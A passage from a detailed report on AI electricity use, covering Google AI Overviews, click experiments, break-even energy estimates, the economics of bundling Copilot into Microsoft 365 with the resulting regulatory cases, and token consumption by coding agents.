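Unless the published figures are far too low, short text answers account for very little of AI's electricity use. Ostrovsky attributes much of the growth to training larger models. The Microsoft researchers similarly conclude that training, the speed of adoption and the concentration of new data centres strain power grids more than inference does. Their employer sells AI services, but their conclusion is consistent with the arithmetic.

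AI used a few percent of American electricity in mid-2026, less than lighting or air conditioning. Ostrovsky estimates that if recent trends continue, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, close to the 120 gigawatts that all of US industry averaged in 2025. Vahdat and colleagues cite a more moderate projection from the International Energy Agency, in which worldwide electricity use by data centres of all kinds more than doubles between 2024 and 2030, to about 3% of global consumption.

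### A trivial amount per person, a large total

One to 2.5 trillion summaries a year, divided among 2.5 billion users, is 400 to 1,000 per person. At 0.24 Wh each, a person's summaries use 0.1 to 0.24 kWh a year, as much as an average American household uses in 5 to 12 minutes. Even at 3 Wh each, they would use no more than the household does in about two and a half hours.

Ostrovsky makes the same point about chatbots. A household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. On this reading, people who worry about their own footprint should focus on heating, travel and food, and guilt about AI answers is a distraction. This conclusion holds for every estimate of energy per answer in the table.

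Critics such as Joshi reply that figures for single prompts divert attention from the total. He has accused the industry of "selective disclosure" and points out that generative systems use less energy to produce text than any other kind of output. A company that publishes only the energy used by a median text prompt does not disclose how much electricity its AI uses overall.

This criticism is particularly strong for unrequested output. Energy per prompt is a sensible measure for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question, but Google decides which searches produce an AI Overview, and it does so for billions of people.

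If Google raised the share of searches with a summary from 15% to 43%, as in Similarweb's figures, it would generate an extra 1.4 trillion summaries a year without users changing a setting or asking for anything new. At 0.24 Wh each, these would use about 0.34 TWh, slightly more than the estimate for all the prompts people sent to ChatGPT.

A large total does not by itself show that a feature is wasteful, because almost anything that 2.5 billion people do online uses a lot of electricity, and the benefits add up too. Removing the summaries would also do little to slow the growth in Google's electricity use. At the 2025 pace, its annual use grew by another 0.24 to 0.6 TWh every one to three weeks.

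The individual figure is the right one for a person deciding whether to avoid AI answers, and it gives them little reason to do so. Google's choice of default affects the whole 0.24 to 0.6 TWh, so the company should weigh that total against what people get from the summaries.

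## Whether people use the unrequested answers, and what the answers replace

An AI summary that nobody asked for may be worth its electricity if it saves the reader further searches or visits to websites. If the reader ignores it, or would have done just as well without it, the electricity is wasted. Browsing records only show what people click after seeing a summary, so finding out what they would have done without one requires an experiment.

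### What people do after seeing a summary

The Pew study of 900 American adults, which found AI Overviews on 18% of Google searches in March 2025, also recorded what people did next. Chapekis and colleagues compared visits to result pages with and without a summary:

| Next action | With an AI Overview | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
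| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | n/a |

The gaps in clicks and ended sessions remained after adjusting for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But Google decides which searches get a summary, and it may choose ones that would have led to fewer clicks anyway. The study also counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds, even to switch to another app. Google disputed the findings, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

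Even if the figures are right, they are hard to interpret. Someone who leaves without clicking may have found the answer in the summary, skipped the summary and read the short extracts under the ordinary links, or given up.

Clicks are also ambiguous evidence of satisfaction. In ordinary web search, researchers treat a visit of more than 30 seconds as a sign that the page was useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that after an AI summary, the same visit could mean that the summary left the question unanswered or that it made the reader curious to learn more. They collected ratings of AI summaries for 6,589 searches on a commercial search engine, then trained a language model to interpret each click using the query, the summary and the page the person opened.

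### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided part of this problem by randomly choosing who saw the summaries. They paid 1,065 American desktop users to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks in early 2026. The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 of them and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal results, and the remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query.

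About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. For those searches, the results were:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% |

The two groups behaved alike on searches that did not trigger an Overview, which suggests that the summaries caused the difference. When the researchers later swapped the groups, the behaviour reversed too, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. In a June version of the paper, the researchers revised the fall in clicks from 38% to 39.8%.

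The summaries therefore prevented about one website visit for every four shown, so people were not simply ignoring them. But more than half of these searches would have ended without a click anyway. Overall, the summaries increased the number of searches without a click by about 18 per 100.

Hiding Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared, raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding those lower down had no effect, with 0.68 clicks per search with them and 0.69 without. The lower Overviews are the most likely to be waste, although some people may have read them and also clicked a link.

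#### Repeat searches, satisfaction and time

Over the two weeks, the group that saw summaries made an average of 98 searches per person, and the group without them made about 5 fewer. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment supports neither the idea that summaries save people from searching again nor Google's report that people search more when they use AI Overviews.

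Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Over 95% of each group had noticed no change in their search results or were unsure. Agarwal told Eric Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people use a summary when it is at the top of the page but are equally happy visiting links when it isn't there. He added that a survey after two weeks could miss small gains in convenience. The survey could detect a large drop in satisfaction, though, since the AI Mode group's rating was only 2.9.

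Google has said that Overviews mainly eliminate "bounce clicks", in which people open a page and quickly leave. The revised paper found no sign of this. Search Engine Journal reports that in both groups, about 18% of website visits ended within ten seconds, and people spent similar amounts of time on the sites. The visits that summaries prevented were therefore probably of ordinary length, which matters for estimating the energy they would have used. The comparison doesn't show whether people answered their questions faster, because reading a summary also takes time.

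#### Evidence from Wikipedia and academic search

The effect also appears outside the experiment. Google made Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but didn't start doing so in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this gap to compare search traffic to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German, and did the same for French. By the end of 2024, English traffic had fallen by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

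These declines are much smaller than the experiment's 38%, partly because they cover all search traffic to the articles, including searches that produced no summary. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Wikipedia may also lose fewer visits than other sites.

AI summaries may replace fewer clicks and searches when people need the original sources. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 30 people used a social science search engine with and without AI summaries. They rarely expanded the summaries. They clicked and rephrased their searches slightly less often when summaries were available, but the study was too small to establish that the difference was real.

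### How many summaries have to be useful to break even

A feature breaks even on energy when its useful summaries save as much as all its summaries use:

**share that must be useful = energy per summary ÷ energy saved by each useful summary**

A useful summary could save several things:

- **A further search:** Vanderbauwhede's updated estimate is 0.04 Wh, while Google's figure from 2009 is 0.3 Wh.
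- **A minute on a laptop:** *As We May Search* (2026) measured 0.77 watts for a laptop's processor while a remote server answered a query, or about 0.01 Wh a minute. That leaves out the screen. If the whole laptop drew 10 watts, a minute would use 0.17 Wh.
- **A browsing session on a phone:** Duprat (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Efficiency Inversion*, adds up the energy for searches, page loads, advertising, the mobile network and the phone. For complex questions, his central estimate is that a web search session uses 5.4 times as much energy as getting the answer from a chatbot. If the chatbot session used 0.24 Wh, the web session would use about 1.3 Wh.

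The table gives the share of summaries that would have to be useful, based on three of the earlier estimates of the energy one summary uses. "Never" means the feature would use more energy than it saved even if every summary were useful.

| What each useful summary saves | 0.07 Wh per summary | 0.24 Wh | 0.7 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search at 0.04 Wh | Never | Never | Never |
| A search at 0.3 Wh | 23% | 80% | Never |
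| A minute on a 10-watt laptop | 42% | Never | Never |
| A phone session at 1.3 Wh | 5% | 18% | 54% |

The bottom row favors AI Overviews because Duprat compares web search with a chatbot used instead of it, whereas an Overview is added to a search that has already run. His result also depends on the task. He finds that a chatbot and a web search use about the same energy for simple queries that need no click, on Wi-Fi, and that reasoning models use more than a web search session. Finding an answer sooner saves no energy on the device if the person keeps using the device for something else.

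The desktop experiment allows a more direct estimate, because it shows how much browsing an average summary replaced, whether or not it was useful. At 0.23 website visits per summary and no measurable saving in searches, the break-even point for a 0.24 Wh summary is:

**0.24 Wh ÷ 0.23 visits ≈ 1 Wh per visit avoided**

A 10-watt laptop uses that much in six minutes. For a summary that uses only 0.07 Wh, the break-even point is 0.3 Wh, which the laptop uses in just under two minutes. Counting the energy used by the network and the website's servers would shorten both times.

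The experiment can't rule out a small saving in searches. At the favourable end of its margin of error, each summary would have saved about 0.3 searches, or between 0.01 and 0.09 Wh. That wouldn't offset the energy used by a 0.24 Wh summary unless each avoided visit also saved a lot of energy.

On a desktop computer, then, an Overview that uses 0.24 Wh probably uses more energy than it saves, while one that uses much less might break even. If each avoided visit saved one minute of laptop use, the savings would offset about a sixth of the 0.24 Wh. The same offset across all AI Overviews would reduce the earlier estimate of 0.24 to 0.6 TWh a year to a net 0.2 to 0.5 TWh. The savings could be larger on phones because mobile networks use more energy, but the experiment didn't include phones.

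Google could improve the balance by generating fewer summaries for questions that don't need them. For *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked Google for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. The AI Overviews drew on an average of almost six web pages for an answer of one or two words. One overview gave Atlanta as the capital of the country Georgia. Kirsten and colleagues note that a long answer or an extensive search may add nothing for such questions.

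### Requested answers can be unnecessary too

Asking for an AI answer doesn't prove that AI was needed. Jennings, Deb and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety*, examined prompts that people had chosen to send to chatbots. "Digital sobriety" means using software only when it is genuinely necessary. The researchers drew 200 prompts about software at random from a filtered public log, discarded 52 that were repeated or unsuitable, and classified the other 148 by hand:

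- **Factoid:** 64 prompts, or 43.2%, had a known answer or a standard solution, such as an explanation of how a common sorting method works.
- **Complex:** 61 prompts, or 41.2%, required reasoning, for example to choose between approaches.
- **Convenience:** 23 prompts, or 15.5%, asked for things like standard code with different names. The researchers did not decide whether these needed AI.

They conclude that conventional search could have answered at least 43.2% of the prompts. That share may not hold for chatbot use in general, because all the prompts came from one log and concerned software. The filter also kept only prompts with a sentence that began with a word such as "how", "what" or "explain", which favours questions suited to a search engine. With only 148 prompts, random sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way. A web search also would not have worked for some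 of the factoid prompts, such as one asking how often a phrase appeared in a text the user had supplied.

The study's energy estimate is weaker still. Jennings and colleagues suggest that avoiding unnecessary prompts could cut energy use by about 45%, assuming 0.3 Wh for an AI query and 0.03 Wh for a web search. They cite Google's 2009 post for the search figure, but that post gives 0.3 Wh, at which switching to search would save nothing. Vanderbauwhede's estimate of 0.04 Wh is close to theirs, but it doesn't include the web pages a person would open after searching.

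### Code suggestions that programmers reject

Paid AI products also generate output that people throw away. Code completion is the clearest example, because the software records whether the programmer accepts each suggestion. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) reports that more than 900,000 GitHub Copilot users accepted nearly 30% of its suggestions on average. In a 2025 study of Copilot at the software company ZoomInfo, developers accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines.

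At an acceptance rate of 30%, the tool shows more than three suggestions for each one the programmer keeps, so the energy per accepted suggestion is more than three times the energy of generating one. The true multiple is probably higher, because acceptance rates generally leave out suggestions that the tool discards before anyone sees them.

Rejected suggestions can still be useful, since a programmer may take an idea from one and type something different. Programmers may also delete code they have accepted. Acceptance rates can't be compared directly with the 18 in 100 searches where an Overview replaced a click, because a reader can learn something from a summary without doing anything a researcher could record.

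### What people say they want

People have mixed opinions of AI summaries. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults on AI summaries in search results. Among those who had seen them, about 20% found them extremely or very useful, roughly half found them somewhat useful, and 28% found them not too useful or not useful at all. In the academic search study by Schott and colleagues, 15 of the 30 participants preferred having summaries and 8 did not.

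Friedman argues in *No, People Don’t Want More AI In Their Life* that companies wrongly assume people crave new AI features and that many of these features have "low adoption and retention". He cites no survey to support this, so his article shows that some people strongly dislike AI features but not how many.

Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how comfortable they were using AI tools to find information. Hiding the summaries increased website clicks by about 0.28 per search among the more comfortable participants and by 0.15 among the others, so even those who said they were less comfortable with AI tools were using the summaries in place of some website visits.

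People reacted much more strongly to AI Mode. Those in that group were more likely to remove the extension, and some installed other extensions that restored plain web results. By contrast, people whose Overviews disappeared kept the extension about as often as those who still saw them. Most participants apparently tolerated the summaries but didn't miss them once they were gone.

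## Who pays for bundled, free and metered AI

People who see an AI Overview pay nothing for it, but Google has to buy the chips, buildings and electricity that produce it. How a company recovers that money affects which AI features it offers, who gets them and how much each person can use.

### Who bears the cost of one more response

| Arrangement | Example | Who pays for one more response |
|---|---|---|
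| Free access | AI Overviews, free chatbots | The company, using money from advertisers or investors |
| Bundling | Copilot in Microsoft 365 | The company, which recovers the cost from everyone who buys the suite |
| Flat subscription | A monthly chatbot plan | The company, which recovers the cost from all subscribers |
| Metering | A programming interface that charges per token | The user |

Only metering charges the person who causes the cost. Advertisers pay for free search and recover the money through the prices of what they sell. Alphabet's annual report lists about $198 billion in revenue from Google Search and related services in 2024, or roughly 4 cents for each of 5 trillion searches. Google can therefore afford to add a summary to a search even if the summary earns nothing. A free chatbot that doesn't cover its costs with advertising depends on investors who accept losses now in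 the hope of profits later.

When AI is bundled into a software suite, all the suite's customers share the cost, including those who never use the AI. A flat AI subscription spreads the cost only among people who chose to buy it, though light users still subsidise heavy ones.

The arrangements also give sellers different incentives. A company that sells a flat subscription loses money on every extra response, so it saves money by using smaller models and giving shorter answers. A company that charges by the token earns more when its model writes more, although customers who notice the higher bill may move to a competitor.

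None of these prices necessarily covers environmental damage. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190. At that rate, the 0.09 grams emitted for a median Gemini prompt, counted with the location-based method, causes about 0.002 cents of damage. Adding that to the price of a response would barely change anyone's bill.

### Electricity is a small part of the cost

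At an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 0.24 Wh used by the median Gemini prompt costs:

**0.00024 kWh × 8 cents ≈ 0.002 cents**

The electricity for a thousand such responses costs about 2 cents. The estimated 0.24 to 0.6 TWh a year for all AI Overviews would cost $19 million to $48 million, or 0.01 to 0.02% of Google's 2024 search revenue.

Chips and buildings cost much more than electricity. Suppose an accelerator, with its share of the server and the data centre, costs $40,000 and lasts four years. If it and its supporting equipment draw a steady 1.2 kilowatts, they will use about 42,000 kWh over that time, which costs $3,400. The hardware behind each response would then cost about 0.023 cents, 12 times as much as the electricity. These figures exclude staff and the development of new models.

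Industry totals also suggest that hardware accounts for most of the cost. According to *Position*, capital spending by the largest US cloud companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, while all the world's data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would have cost $33 billion. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the companies were expanding quickly and will use the new equipment for years.

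Electricity can still limit how much AI a company supplies. *Position* argues that in some regions the scarce resource is now the power and cooling available to run chips, rather than the chips themselves. A company there can't simply buy more electricity at 8 cents. If it uses its limited power to generate free summaries, it gives up what it could have earned by selling that capacity.

Prices are a poor guide to any of these costs. *Position* notes that listed prices per million tokens differ more than tenfold between major providers, but doesn't treat this as evidence of what a token costs to produce. Models differ in quality and speed, and some companies may sell below cost to attract customers.

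### Why companies bundle

*Bundling Information Goods*, by Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson (1999), gives the standard economic explanation for software bundles. It covers products that cost almost nothing to copy, such as software and digital news. People disagree about how much any one of these products is worth, but they disagree less about the average value of a large collection, because each person likes some items and has little use for others.

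Suppose each customer values a program at anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. The seller's best single price is $50. Half the customers buy at that price, so revenue averages $25 per customer.

If the seller bundles two such programs and customers' valuations of them are unrelated, the best price for the pair is about $82. Two-thirds of customers buy, and revenue rises to about $27 per program. With hundreds of programs, almost everyone values the bundle at close to $50 per program, because the average of *n* unrelated valuations, each with variance σ², has variance σ² ÷ *n*. The seller can charge slightly less than $50 per program and sell to nearly everyone, which almost doubles the original revenue.

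Bundling also gets the software to more people. When the seller charges $50 for a single program, someone who values it at $30 goes without, even though another copy would cost the seller nothing.

This benefit depends on copies being free. If supplying each program cost $45 per customer, a very large bundle would bring in at most $50 per program from each customer, for a profit of at most $5. If the seller instead sold each program separately for $72.50, only 27.5% of customers would buy it, but profit per program would average about $7.60 across all customers. In this example, separate sales become more profitable once the cost passes about $41. The bundle would also supply programs to many people who value them at less than the cost of supplying them.

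AI falls between these cases because most of its running cost arises when people use it, not when they buy it. A customer who never clicks a Copilot button adds almost nothing to Microsoft's inference costs, so the original argument for bundling still largely applies. But if extra responses are free, people may request some that are worth less to them than they cost to produce. A feature that runs without a request makes this problem worse, because it also incurs costs for customers who don't want it.

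#### An example with two customers

Ana and Ben each value an office suite at $100 a year. Ana would pay another $60 for an AI assistant, but Ben would pay only $10.

| | Price | Who buys | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sold separately** | Software $100, AI $60 | Both buy the software; Ana also buys the AI | $260 |
| **Bundled** | $110 | Both buy the bundle | $220 |

The seller earns $40 less by bundling here, because a price low enough for Ben undercharges Ana. If the AI runs automatically and costs $20 a year per person, profit is $240 with separate sales and $180 with the bundle. With the bundle, the seller spends $20 on AI for Ben that he values at $10.

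Bundling works better when the people who care least about AI care most about the software. If Ana valued the software at $60 and Ben at $110, each would pay $120 for the bundle, and the seller would take in $240. With separate prices, the seller would take in at most $180.

In the original example, the seller could also offer the suite with AI for $160 and keep a plan without it for $100. Ana would choose the more expensive plan and Ben the cheaper one, which would bring revenue back to $260. But Ben has to know that the cheaper plan exists. If he would rather pay $160 than go to the trouble of leaving the suite, the seller can earn $320 by letting him think those are his only choices. Australia's consumer regulator says Microsoft did roughly this.

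### Copilot in Microsoft 365

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Personal and Family versions of Microsoft 365 in Australia and announced higher prices. It extended the change to other countries in January 2025. Existing subscribers could keep their old features at the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan without Copilot.

| Annual plan | Classic | With Copilot | Difference |
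|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Personal | A$109 | A$159 | A$50 |
| Australia, Family | A$139 | A$179 | A$40 |
| United Kingdom, Personal | £59.99 | £84.99 | £25 |

The Australian prices come from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), and the British prices come from Stanciuc (2026), *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

The extra A$50, or about US$33, would pay for the electricity behind 1.7 million responses at 0.002 cents each. With the hardware estimate above included, it would cover about 130,000 responses a year, or 360 a day. Few people writing letters and household budgets would use that many, so most of the extra money probably goes towards development, other features and profit.

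#### The Australian lawsuit

The ACCC sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025, alleging that the company had misled about 2.7 million Australians whose subscriptions renewed automatically. Microsoft had told them about the change in a blog post and two emails, none of which mentioned the Classic plan. Subscribers saw that plan only after they opened their account page, selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next screen.

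The ACCC describes a customer who bought a Personal plan for A$109 in April 2024. In January 2025, Microsoft emailed the customer that the plan would include AI and the price would rise to A$159. About a week before the renewal date, Microsoft emailed again to say it would charge the new price unless the customer cancelled. The subscription renewed at A$159, and the customer never learned about the A$109 option.

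The regulator alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plan so that more people would end up on the more expensive one. It is asking the court for penalties, compensation for customers and orders restricting Microsoft's future conduct. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court can't work out the benefit, it can use 30% of the company's turnover during the breach instead.

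Microsoft apologised on 6 November 2025 and conceded that it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI (Microsoft, 2025). It offered eligible subscribers who moved to Classic by 31 December a refund of the price difference, backdated to their first renewal after 30 November 2024. People who did nothing stayed on the Copilot plan and got no refund.

iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* cites a report that refunds could reach A$175 million if a large share of customers switched. That looks high, since one year's difference for all 2.7 million people comes to between A$108 million and A$135 million. Microsoft did not estimate how many would accept. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes to 365 users over confusing software tiers* reports that it sent a similar statement to customers in New Zealand.

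The refunds did not end the lawsuit. In a statement published by Office Watch, the ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, welcomed the offer but said it did not come from a settlement.

#### Microsoft's defence

Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, describes the defence that Microsoft later filed. Microsoft admits that the blog post and emails left out the Classic plan, but it disputes that this was misleading. It makes several arguments:

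- **Subscriptions change.** Customers pay for software that improves over time, and Copilot was another improvement rather than a separate product.
- **Classic was a retention offer.** Microsoft says it meant the plan for people who were about to leave. It would receive no further AI updates and would eventually end, so the cancellation process was the natural place to offer it.
- **Customers could find out more.** The emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and a support article and a blog post in January 2025 mentioned Classic.

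Microsoft also says that these were its first price rises for the two plans in Australia since it introduced them in about 2013 and 2014, apart from exchange-rate adjustments. That is a reasonable defence of charging more for the suite, but it does less to explain the price gap between the plans, because Microsoft was still willing to sell the old features at the old price.

Maddocks doubts that Microsoft's main arguments will succeed. Australian courts consider the overall impression that a message gives an ordinary consumer, and these emails appeared to set out two choices when there were three. Calling Classic a retention offer might affect the remedy but probably wouldn't excuse the omission. The firm based its view on the documents each side had filed by July 2026, before the court had tested any evidence. No judgment had been reported by early December.

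The Federal Court dismissed a different consumer-law claim against Microsoft, *Peters v Microsoft*, in November 2026. Carolino (2026) reports in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* that the case concerned emails about one man's idea for browser security. It did not involve Copilot or subscription prices.

#### Italy and the United Kingdom

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened its own investigation on 26 June 2026. It suspects that Microsoft gave customers information about the price rise in fragments and did not make clear that the service now included Copilot and Designer, an AI image tool. The authority is also concerned that Microsoft moved people to the more expensive plan by default. Under Italian consumer law, this could count as an aggressive commercial practice, one that unduly restricts customers' freedom of choice. A Microsoft spokesperson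 said the company would cooperate, Segreti reported for Reuters. The authority had not announced an outcome by early December.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 27 July 2026. It is examining whether Microsoft clearly told customers about their options and the difference in cost before they renewed, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). The CMA has made no finding. It planned to collect evidence until December and publish an update by the end of the year. The law firm TLT notes that the CMA may be able to fine Microsoft up to 10% of its global turnover.

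All three cases concern disclosure and price, not energy or water. If the regulators win, AI use might still fall slightly as people move to plans without it. The effect on electricity use would probably be small, because the people who prefer the Classic plan are likely to be those who seldom used Copilot.

### Bundling and competition law

Consumer law deals with whether customers understood their options. Tying, which means supplying one product only together with a second, falls under competition law when a powerful company uses it to take business from the second product's competitors.

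Davies (2025), in *Innovation or Infringement?*, applies European Union law on tying to generative AI. An earlier case against Microsoft, about its media player, established four conditions that must all be met:

1. The two products are distinct.
2. The company is dominant in the market for the main product.
3. Customers can't get the main product without the other one.
4. The practice is capable of shutting out competitors.

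Davies is a PhD candidate in competition law at University College London and a former Google software engineer. He assumes that Meta is dominant and concentrates on the other conditions. He considers Meta's AI assistant clearly distinct from WhatsApp, the messaging app Meta added it to. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral sell similar assistants as separate products, and people pay for them. The Italian competition authority has been investigating the WhatsApp assistant as a possible abuse of dominance since July 2025.

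AI Overviews are a harder case. Some only rearrange the search results, such as a summary that turns recipe links into a meal plan but still requires the user to open the recipes. Davies sees little reason for concern about these. Others answer the question so fully that people don't visit the websites, and he argues that Google then competes with news publishers. The experiment by Agarwal and Sen supports the claim that people visit fewer websites, finding that summaries prevented about one visit for every four summaries shown.

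Google's Web filter lets people get search results without an AI summary, but it also removes useful features such as the calculator. If Google cited the filter in reply, a court would have to decide whether the filtered version is the same product without AI.

The ACCC's case depends on the Microsoft 365 Classic plan, because it alleges that Microsoft hid that option from customers. But in a tying case, the plan would help Microsoft, since customers who found it could buy the software without Copilot. That defence is weaker for new customers, because Stanciuc reports that Microsoft stopped offering them the Classic plans.

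Davies points out that the European Court of Justice has already rejected product improvement, which companies sometimes use to justify adding AI, as a complete defence. In a case about Google's shopping service, the court held that conduct can be an abuse even if it improves a product.

The CMA is also investigating whether bundles in Microsoft's business software limit customers' choices, including when Microsoft adds AI tools to an existing package. The *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) is separate from the CMA's consumer case, and also covers default settings and designs that steer users towards Microsoft's own products. If the CMA gives Microsoft strategic market status, it could impose rules on how the company behaves without first proving that it broke the law.

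In October 2026, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status. It has until 13 February 2027 to make a final decision, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* lists bundling among the areas where the regulator might act.

The EU's settlement over Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages, is one possible model. Microsoft made a binding commitment to sell its office suites without Teams at a suitably lower price. A similar rule for Copilot would give businesses a reason to leave it out if their staff didn't use it.

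Competition law protects customers' choice between suppliers, so its remedies could just as easily increase AI's footprint. Davies suggests that a dominant platform could comply with the law by letting competitors' assistants work inside its products. WhatsApp users would then have several AI assistants to choose from and might use AI more.

### How much free and paying customers use

Companies limit how much they spend on free users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, free ChatGPT users could send ten messages every five hours before the service switched them to a smaller model. Within weeks, subscribers paying $20 a month could send up to 3,000 messages a week to a version that reasoned at length before answering.

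A subscriber who used that whole allowance would consume about 12 kWh a week, or 51 kWh a month, if each answer took 3.9 Wh, the Microsoft researchers' median for long answers. The electricity would cost OpenAI about $4, and hardware at 12 times that amount would bring the total to more than $50. Hardly anyone sends 3,000 such messages a week, and OpenAI relies on this when it charges $20.

#### Why agents use so much

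Software sends some of the heaviest users' messages for them. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, divides the agents' work into sessions, requests and steps. A programmer might start the first step with one request, such as to fix a failed test. The agent calls a model, runs a tool and sends the result back to the model, then starts each further step itself until it has an answer.

Each call usually includes everything that has happened so far in the session. If every step adds *k* tokens to the conversation, the total input after *n* steps is:

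**total input = *k* × *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2**

If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the input, ten steps send the model 55,000 tokens in total and 100 steps send about 5 million. Ten times as many steps therefore need about 92 times as much input, though a server can reuse most of its earlier work.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that such agents use orders of magnitude more tokens per session than systems that retrieve some documents and answer a question in a single pass, as an AI Overview does.

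Production records show the scale. GitHub Copilot's coding agent, with its median of 68,000 input tokens per request, already sends far more text than a chatbot user does. The TraceLab data cover two other agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *TokTier* (2026) reports that the 43 developers in the data set ran 4,265 sessions, in which the agents made 357,161 calls to a model. An average session works out at:

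- 84 model calls
- 12.9 million input tokens, of which 96% came from the cache
- 44,000 output tokens

The records of 43 developers are enough for a rough energy estimate, though they can't represent all programmers. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculated that a small model uses 669 joules per cached request. At that rate, 84 calls would use 16 Wh of GPU energy, or about 27 Wh with the rest of the equipment, which is about the same as 110 AI Overviews at 0.24 Wh each. Commercial agents generally use much larger models, so the true figure is probably higher.

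A break can also increase the computation a session requires. *TokTier* found that the cache supplied an average of 96% of a call's input when the previous call was less than a minute earlier, but only 17% after a gap of more than an hour. A programmer who resumes a session after lunch may therefore make the server process most of the conversation again.

#### The same work with fewer tokens

Consumption depends on the tool as well as the customer. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) followed a company that used Anthropic's Claude Opus in one period and GLM, an open model on its own servers, in another. It produced a similar amount of code each time:

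| | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 15.31 billion | 20.2 million |
| GLM | 0.9 billion | 5.06 million |

The study attributes the difference in output to Claude Code's long reasoning and its tendency to rewrite whole files. The comparison comes from one company and wasn't a controlled experiment, and similar amounts of code may differ in quality. The token counts don't show which model used more electricity, because the energy per token differs between models.

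Even a metered bill may not track energy use closely. Anthropic's cache supplied 99.3% of the input tokens for Claude Opus, which reduced the company's cost by 88.6% compared with paying the full input price. In the example from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, caching reduced energy use by only 63%, and reading the stored conversation accounted for 86% of the remaining energy. If large commercial models behave similarly, the discount for cached tokens is bigger than the energy saving.

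#### Comparing a year of use

Anthropic's figure of $13 per developer per active day also gives an estimate of daily energy use. At 3 joules per output token, plus the energy for other equipment, a million tokens take about 1.4 kWh. If a seller charges $25 per million tokens, $13 buys tokens that take about 0.75 kWh to generate. The conversion is crude because most of an agent's tokens are input, but the result matches the energy for five delegated tasks at Bahi's estimate of 150 Wh each.

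| Type of user | Assumed use | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI Overviews in search results | 400 to 1,000 summaries at 0.24 Wh | 0.1 to 0.24 kWh |
| Uses a free chatbot | 10 messages a day at 0.6 Wh | 2.2 kWh |
| Uses a paid coding agent | 0.75 kWh a day for 220 days | 165 kWh |

On these assumptions, the programmer uses roughly 700 to 1,700 times as much electricity as someone who only sees unrequested summaries. The exact ratio is uncertain, but the programmer would still use far more even if the estimate of their total were ten times too high.

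In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about 185 times Anthropic's average for developers. The same conversion gives about 140 kWh of electricity a day, which is nearly as much as five American households use and more than one person's AI Overviews would use in 500 years.

List prices may overstate the electricity this work uses, and OpenAI's researchers presumably don't pay for it themselves. They are also far from typical customers, because they build AI for a living and have unusually generous access to it.

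This use isn't necessarily wasteful, despite its large footprint. A programmer who delegates a task wants the result, which may save hours of work, whereas many people didn't notice when their search summaries disappeared. But AI can have a large footprint even when people pay for it or ask for it. At 165 kWh each, between 1.5 and 3.6 million programmers would use as much electricity as all the AI Overviews that Google shows to 2.5 billion people.

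## Whether charging by use or showing the energy cost reduces use

When another AI answer costs nothing extra, people have reason to keep asking until the next answer is worth nothing to them. A meter gives them a reason to skip any answer they value at less than its price. The table shows how this might work for one imaginary person in one week:

| Price per answer | Answers requested | Electricity at 0.24 Wh each |
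|---|---|---|
| Free | 40 | 9.6 Wh |
| 0.5 cents | 20 | 4.8 Wh |
| 2 cents | 10 | 2.4 Wh |
| 10 cents | 4 | 1.0 Wh |

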